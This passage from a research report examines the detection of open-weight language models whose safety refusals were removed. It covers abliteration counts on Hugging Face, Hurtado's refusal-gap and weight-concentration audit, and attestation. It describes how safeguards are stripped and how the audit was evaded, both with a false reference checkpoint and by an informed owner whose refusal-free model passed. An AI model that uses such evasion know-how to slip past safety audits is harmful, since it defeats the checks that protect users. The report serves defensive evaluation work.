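Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the choice to refuse or comply is settled before a model begins to reason. They gave four open-weight reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, they had the model write five separate chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome were settled before the reasoning began, the choice of chain would make no difference. But if all the answers from one chain scored 0 and all those from another scored 1, the scores would vary widely between chains and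 not at all within them, so the outcome would have to depend on the reasoning.

In all four models, fixing the chain of thought made the outcome much more predictable. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003. The researchers then examined 32 prompts for which the reasoning clearly decided the outcome. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the first sentence was often enough to decide it. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

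For such prompts, a measurement at the end of the prompt comes too early, because someone could alter how a model reasons about harmful requests and leave its activations on the prompt almost unchanged. Hurtado gives this as one reason why measuring at the last token misses some altered reasoning models.

Reasoning models have refusal directions, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal less reliably in them than in ordinary chat models. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies three separate directions in the larger GPT-OSS-120B for harmfulness, refusal and whether the reasoning fits the prompt. The refusal direction separated prompts best but did not reliably change the model's behaviour when used to intervene on it. A scanner like AMS, which picks the direction with the clearest separation, could therefore choose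 one that has little influence on behaviour.

An examiner could instead measure activations during the reasoning. But each model writes its own chain of thought, and a different one each time, so a difference in activations might only reflect a difference in the text. For a fair comparison, the examiner would have to give both models the same prepared reasoning and choose passages where an intact model is still likely to refuse.

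## An audit of public checkpoints and its dependence on a trusted original

The laboratory studies measured a few dozen altered models, but people have uploaded thousands. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories (pages that each hold the files of one model or dataset) connected with safety removal. These included the 3,471 originals mentioned earlier, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the 17,727 search results and nobody measured its error rate.

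Until November 2025, uploaders published about 89 original safety-removed models a month. A tool called Heretic then automated the work, and the average rose to about 338 over the next four and a half months. Including copies, uploads reached 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026.

Other counts differ mainly because they define the target differently. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face at the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July. A year earlier, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories using a wider set of keywords that included "roleplay". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 models under an even broader definition, and its list includes the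 base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 in its developer's original version.

The labels are generally accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that a selection of modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified ones. In a test of 27 models reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), the two models with safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

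Safety-removed models are still a small part of what the platform hosts. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. About 734,000 of them were less than six months old, or about 122,000 new ones a month, so safety-removed models made up less than 1% of uploads. The total had passed 3 million by September, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

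But that total also includes image generators, speech recognizers and much else. Half of the older repositories were smaller than 300 MiB, which is too small for nearly all current chatbots. If half of the new ones are also that small, safety-removed models made up 1.4% to 1.8% of the larger uploads.

All these counts depend largely on what uploaders wrote in names, tags and descriptions. Nobody knows how many uploaders removed a model's safety training without saying so, and a platform can find those models only by testing or measuring them.

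### The refusal gap

In July 2026, Hurtado published an audit that compares a candidate checkpoint with a reference model using one measurement of activations and one of weights.

The measurement of activations starts from the refusal direction, r, which Hurtado computes at each of the middle layers of the reference model. The gap for any model M is then

gap(M) = average over the middle layers of (μ₊ − μ₋) · r

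where μ₊ and μ₋ are M's own average activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts. The audit uses the ratio

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

A candidate with intact refusals should have a ρ near 1, and ρ should fall towards 0 as the refusals disappear.

In the earlier example with two activations, the averages differed by (3, 4) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8), so the gap was 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Suppose the averages of an altered copy differ by (3, −1). Its gap along the same direction is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so ρ = 1/5 = 0.2. The copy still responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts, but the difference is mostly perpendicular to the original's refusal direction.

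Hurtado used 500 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a harmful request from a published test set with a harmless instruction that began with the same verb and covered a similar topic. Matching the prompts this way keeps differences in subject and phrasing from dominating the result. It doesn't separate refusal from recognition of harm, because only one prompt in each pair is harmful.

Dividing by the reference's gap lets one threshold work for models with very different activations. Hurtado tested ρ against AMS, the scanner that measures separation in standard deviations, on model families not used to set the threshold. ρ detected 83% of the safety-removed models, while AMS detected 35% without a reference and 42% with one.

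### How concentrated the weight difference is

The weight measurement comes from WeightWatch, a method that Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed in *Watch the Weights* to find out what fine-tuning had done to a model. They subtract each of the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's matching one, then split the difference, ΔW, into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength. The strongest directions corresponded to behaviours that the fine-tuning had added.

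One test model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. Activations along a direction taken from ΔW cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Across nine sets of models with such triggers, WeightWatch flagged between 56% and 100% of the answers to triggered prompts and falsely flagged at most about 1% of ordinary inputs. It used none of the fine-tuning data, which is useful to an examiner who doesn't know what an uploader trained on.

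WeightWatch needs the base model, though. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried the same analysis on the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

Hurtado reduces all this to one number, the share of the weight difference that lies in its strongest direction:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW, σ₂ the next largest, and so on. If ΔW has singular values of 3 and 1, E₁ = 9/10 = 0.9. If it has ten equal singular values, E₁ = 0.1. Abliteration suppresses one direction, so its change is highly concentrated and E₁ is close to 1. The audit averages E₁ over two matrices in each middle layer.

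WeightWatch examines which directions changed and which inputs activate them. The reduction to E₁ keeps only how concentrated the change is, so an examiner can't tell from a high E₁ what the edit was for.

### Why the audit needs both signals

The refusal gap misses safety removal that works along several directions at once, as removal with Heretic can, because r captures only part of the change. It also misses removal in some reasoning models where refusal is determined only during reasoning. In both cases the change to the weights is still concentrated, so E₁ remains high.

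E₁ has the opposite weakness, because it also rises for concentrated edits unrelated to refusals, and even for edits that strengthen refusals. When Hurtado trained refusals back into an abliterated model, the model went from refusing 12% of harmful requests to refusing all of them, but E₁ was still 1.0.

Hurtado standardizes each signal and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

The function z subtracts the average for a set of models and divides by the standard deviation. The minus sign makes a low refusal gap count towards suspicion. The table applies the formula to invented checkpoints, assuming that ρ and E₁ both average 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2 respectively.

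| Invented checkpoint | ρ | E₁ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety removal along one direction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Safety removal along several directions | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but concentrated edit | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| Strengthened refusals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 would catch both kinds of safety removal and clear the two harmless edits. It would also flag the model with strengthened refusals, which has the same score as one of the models that lost them.

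Hurtado reports a correlation of −0.41 between the two signals, ρ and E₁. Safety removal lowers ρ and raises E₁, so the negative correlation means that the signals tend to agree, not that they complement each other, as Hurtado suggests. They are useful together because they agree fairly loosely, so one can be right when the other is wrong.

In one of Hurtado's control experiments, an edit along a direction unrelated to r left ρ at 0.99, while E₁ rose to 1.0. The edited model still refused harmful requests, so the refusal gap was accurate and the weight signal was a false alarm. Hurtado instead counts this as an evasion of the refusal gap that the weight signal caught, so the experiment also supports less than it seems to.

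### From 273 checkpoints to 94

Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from four families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. Scoring each one required downloading all its weights, generating answers and running the audit on a single workstation with 64 GB of memory, and Hurtado scored only 71. Hurtado says that computing power set this limit and that nobody picked the 71 for their results, but the limit probably favours small models.

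A *guard model*, Qwen3Guard, then classified each checkpoint's answers to harmful requests to test whether the checkpoint had stopped refusing. By this test, 57 had. Hurtado excluded the other 14, which still refused although the registry listed them as altered too. A separate group of 37 harmless edits brought the total to 94.

Excluding the 14 checkpoints makes the test cleaner than a platform's actual work. They were a fifth of the checkpoints processed, so a platform would encounter many like them, and an audit that partly measures editing might well flag them. If it flagged all 14, the false positive rate at Hurtado's main threshold would be 37% instead of 14%.

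The labels seem sound. Hurtado had a second guard model, from another developer, judge the saved answers from 59 checkpoints, and it agreed with the first on 55. In three of the four disagreements, the checkpoint had complied without writing anything the second guard considered harmful.

But the choice of labels limits what the audit can prove. The audit is meant to find altered checkpoints without relying on their answers, yet Hurtado scored it by how well it reproduced a verdict based on those answers. It might catch a model that behaves well on the guard's test and badly elsewhere, as the work on triggers suggests, but this experiment couldn't have shown whether it does.

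### Results on public checkpoints

To estimate how well the audit would work on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set the threshold on all families but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each family. The AUROC in the table covers all 94 checkpoints, and the other columns report results on the left-out families.

| Measurement | AUROC | Safety-removed models detected | Harmless edits flagged |
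|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap (ρ) | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight concentration (E₁) | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| AMS with a reference | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |

Combining the signals helped most clearly on unfamiliar families, where adding the refusal gap to E₁ raised detection from 72% to 90% without increasing false positives. The improvement in AUROC over E₁ alone is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.09.

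All these rates are imprecise because the sample is small. The interval for the combined detection rate runs from 81% to 96%, and for false positives from 3% to 22%. The families also overlap, because the distilled DeepSeek models are Qwen models. When Hurtado left out one of those two groups, the other could still influence the threshold.

The errors by type of edit come from the threshold that Hurtado set on the full sample.

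| Type of checkpoint | Number | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-removed | 57 | 4 missed |
| Harmless fine-tune | 26 | 3 flagged |
| Merge | 9 | 2 flagged |
| Instruction-tuned | 2 | 0 flagged |

The four missed models were ordinary abliterations, not products of the newer methods that defeat the refusal gap. Most of the false positives were fine-tunes, although Hurtado says that they concentrate in merges. Merges did have a higher false positive rate, at 22% against 12% for fine-tunes, but only two merges were flagged, so the difference could easily be chance.

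None of the 37 harmless edits strengthened refusals, so Hurtado calls the false positive rate optimistic for platforms that host models edited that way. The harmless set also contained no quantized models, which may be the more important omission because compressed copies make up two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs found. Quantization rounds every weight, which changes ΔW, and Hurtado doesn't report how this affects the audit.

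### When few uploads are altered

How many flags are correct depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the proportion p of uploads that have lost their safety training:

share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The earlier example of 1,000 uploads used the rates from the sample Hurtado used to choose the threshold. The rates for unfamiliar families are fairer, but at the same 2% prevalence they give almost the same result, with about one flag in seven correct.

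| Safety-removed share of uploads | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 61%, as in Hurtado's sample | 93% |

The same audit looks excellent in a sample where most models are altered and poor on a platform where few are. If 2% of models are altered, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 8% to 38%, depending on where the false positive rate falls within its interval.

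A prevalence of 2% is slightly above the estimate for larger uploads, and most of the models counted in that estimate were uploaded by people who advertise what they did. If a platform found those models by keyword and audited only the rest, the prevalence among the rest would be lower and an even smaller share of flags would be correct.

The audit would flag about 6,500 harmless models for review each month if it covered 60,000 uploads, roughly the monthly number of new repositories over 300 MiB. Reviewers could send each flagged model some harmful requests, which would clear most of the harmless ones. But a platform able to test thousands of models this way might prefer to test every upload and skip the audit.

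Even after a correct flag, the platform must still decide what to do. Stokel-Walker notes that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and that removing a model's safeguards isn't necessarily the same as designing it for those purposes. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber", but another abliterated version by the same uploader stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about the difference. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, argues that removing refusals only makes a model answer questions.

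Removing models from Hugging Face also has limited effect. Triangle104, an account that had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that the account's models persist as downstream copies. Some models with their safeguards removed are also available from Ollama, a registry that Hugging Face doesn't control.

### A dishonest reference and an informed owner

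Hurtado also tested what happens when the uploader knows about the audit. Both signals compare the candidate with a reference, so the result means nothing if the uploader can choose a false one. In the extreme case, a model is compared with itself, so the weights don't differ and ρ is exactly 1. Hurtado tried a less obvious false reference on two altered checkpoints, and both passed the audit. The uploader needed no training or computing power.

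An honest mistake in choosing the original does less harm. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the family's pretrained base model instead of the chat model it came from. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for the audit to detect the alteration. This is only one example, but it suggests that a trustworthy close relative may be good enough when the exact parent is uncertain.

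The other failure occurs even with an honest reference. Hurtado acted as an informed owner with the full weights of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model passed the audit on both signals, although the guard judged its answers to all 20 harmful test prompts unsafe. It scored 0.58 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.51 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.59 and 0.57 for the original.

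This adversary wanted a model that looks intact, unlike the adversaries in the tests of TrFP and AttnDiff, so the audit's clear failure bears directly on the integrity question. Keeping the prompts secret didn't help. Hurtado measured ρ on prompts that the owner hadn't used, and it still looked normal. E₁ doesn't use prompts, so anyone with the reference model can compute it.

One successful evasion proves that evasion is possible, but not that it is generally easy. Hurtado tested one small model from one family, and a larger model might lose more of its ability. Six ordinary fine-tunes of Qwen models lost their refusals, and the weight signal still showed the loss, so a model is unlikely to evade both signals by accident the way DarkIdol evaded AMS.

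The evading model's ρ of 1.82 was also a possible clue, because an intact model's should be near 1. The audit treats a higher ρ as less suspicious, so this counted in the model's favour. A rule that also flagged unusually high values might have caught it, but an owner who knew the rule could aim for a more ordinary value. The guard's 20 prompts exposed the model without this change, because the loss of refusals was still visible when the model was asked harmful questions.

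### What a signed original adds

Hurtado proposes guarding against false references with *attestation*, cryptographic or hardware evidence that a file is the one its publisher released. In the simplest form, the publisher hashes the original checkpoint and signs the hash with a private key. The platform verifies the signature with the matching public key, hashes its own copy and checks that the two hashes match. It can then use that copy as the reference and refuse any that an uploader supplies. A false reference would fail these checks rather than produce a good score unnoticed.

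The platform still has to work out which signed original to use. It could start with the parent that the uploader names, but a dishonest uploader might name the wrong one. The platform could therefore use a lineage fingerprint, such as the independence tests by Zhu and colleagues, to check whether the candidate descends from the declared parent.

Hurtado also suggests running a refusal audit on the declared parent, to expose an altered model that somebody presents as an original. This idea is untested, and it would be hard to apply to developers whose own releases rarely refuse, such as the Mistral model that complied with 95% of harmful requests in Messenger's test. A valid signature would prove where that model came from, but the model would still be a poor baseline for judging whether another model's refusals are intact.

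A signed hash is of little use for judging altered models, because harmless and harmful derivatives both fail to match it. If the platform accepted only exact copies of signed files, it would exclude nearly everything people use open weights for, so it would need some other way to judge derivatives. A signed reference also wouldn't have stopped Hurtado's informed owner.

A list of hashes of known safety-removed files would likewise catch exact copies but miss every new compressed version.

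Hardware evidence could in principle cover derivatives as well. A protected part of the processor would sign a record of which weights entered a training run and which came out, which would establish which model was the parent without a fingerprint. But the record would be equally authentic whether the run removed the model's refusals or was harmless, so an examiner would still need to know what the training data contained or test the resulting model. Most models already on public platforms have no such record, and an uploader who fine-tunes on a home computer has little reason to create one.

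### From a file to a served system

Many people use a model through an online service and never see its weights. Their answers come from the whole *served system*, which includes the weights, the operator's instructions to the model, any filters on requests and answers, the settings for choosing words, and the routing that decides which copy of which model handles a request. An operator can change any part other than the weights without changing the weights' hash.

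Such changes can matter as much as an edit to the weights. In the pilot test that CTC Sentinel describes, the models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the weights and the technical content of the request were the same. An operator's instructions also reach the model as text, so they could plausibly shift its behaviour in a similar way. Filters can have the opposite effect, blocking harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses.

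10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models with their safeguards removed, and classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. It describes the malware generators among them as conventional applications that run weights others had already published and get their malicious purpose from their prompts, tools and interface. An audit of the checkpoint would give the same result for such an application as for an ordinary chatbot running the same file.

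Venice.ai sells access to well-known models alongside models whose safeguards have been removed, including one it commissioned. Customers of a service like this receive only text, so they can't compute a hash or compare weights and have to trust the operator's statement of which model answered. For customers to verify that statement, the operator would have to attest to the weights, instructions, filters, settings and routing together, and issue new evidence each time any of them changed.
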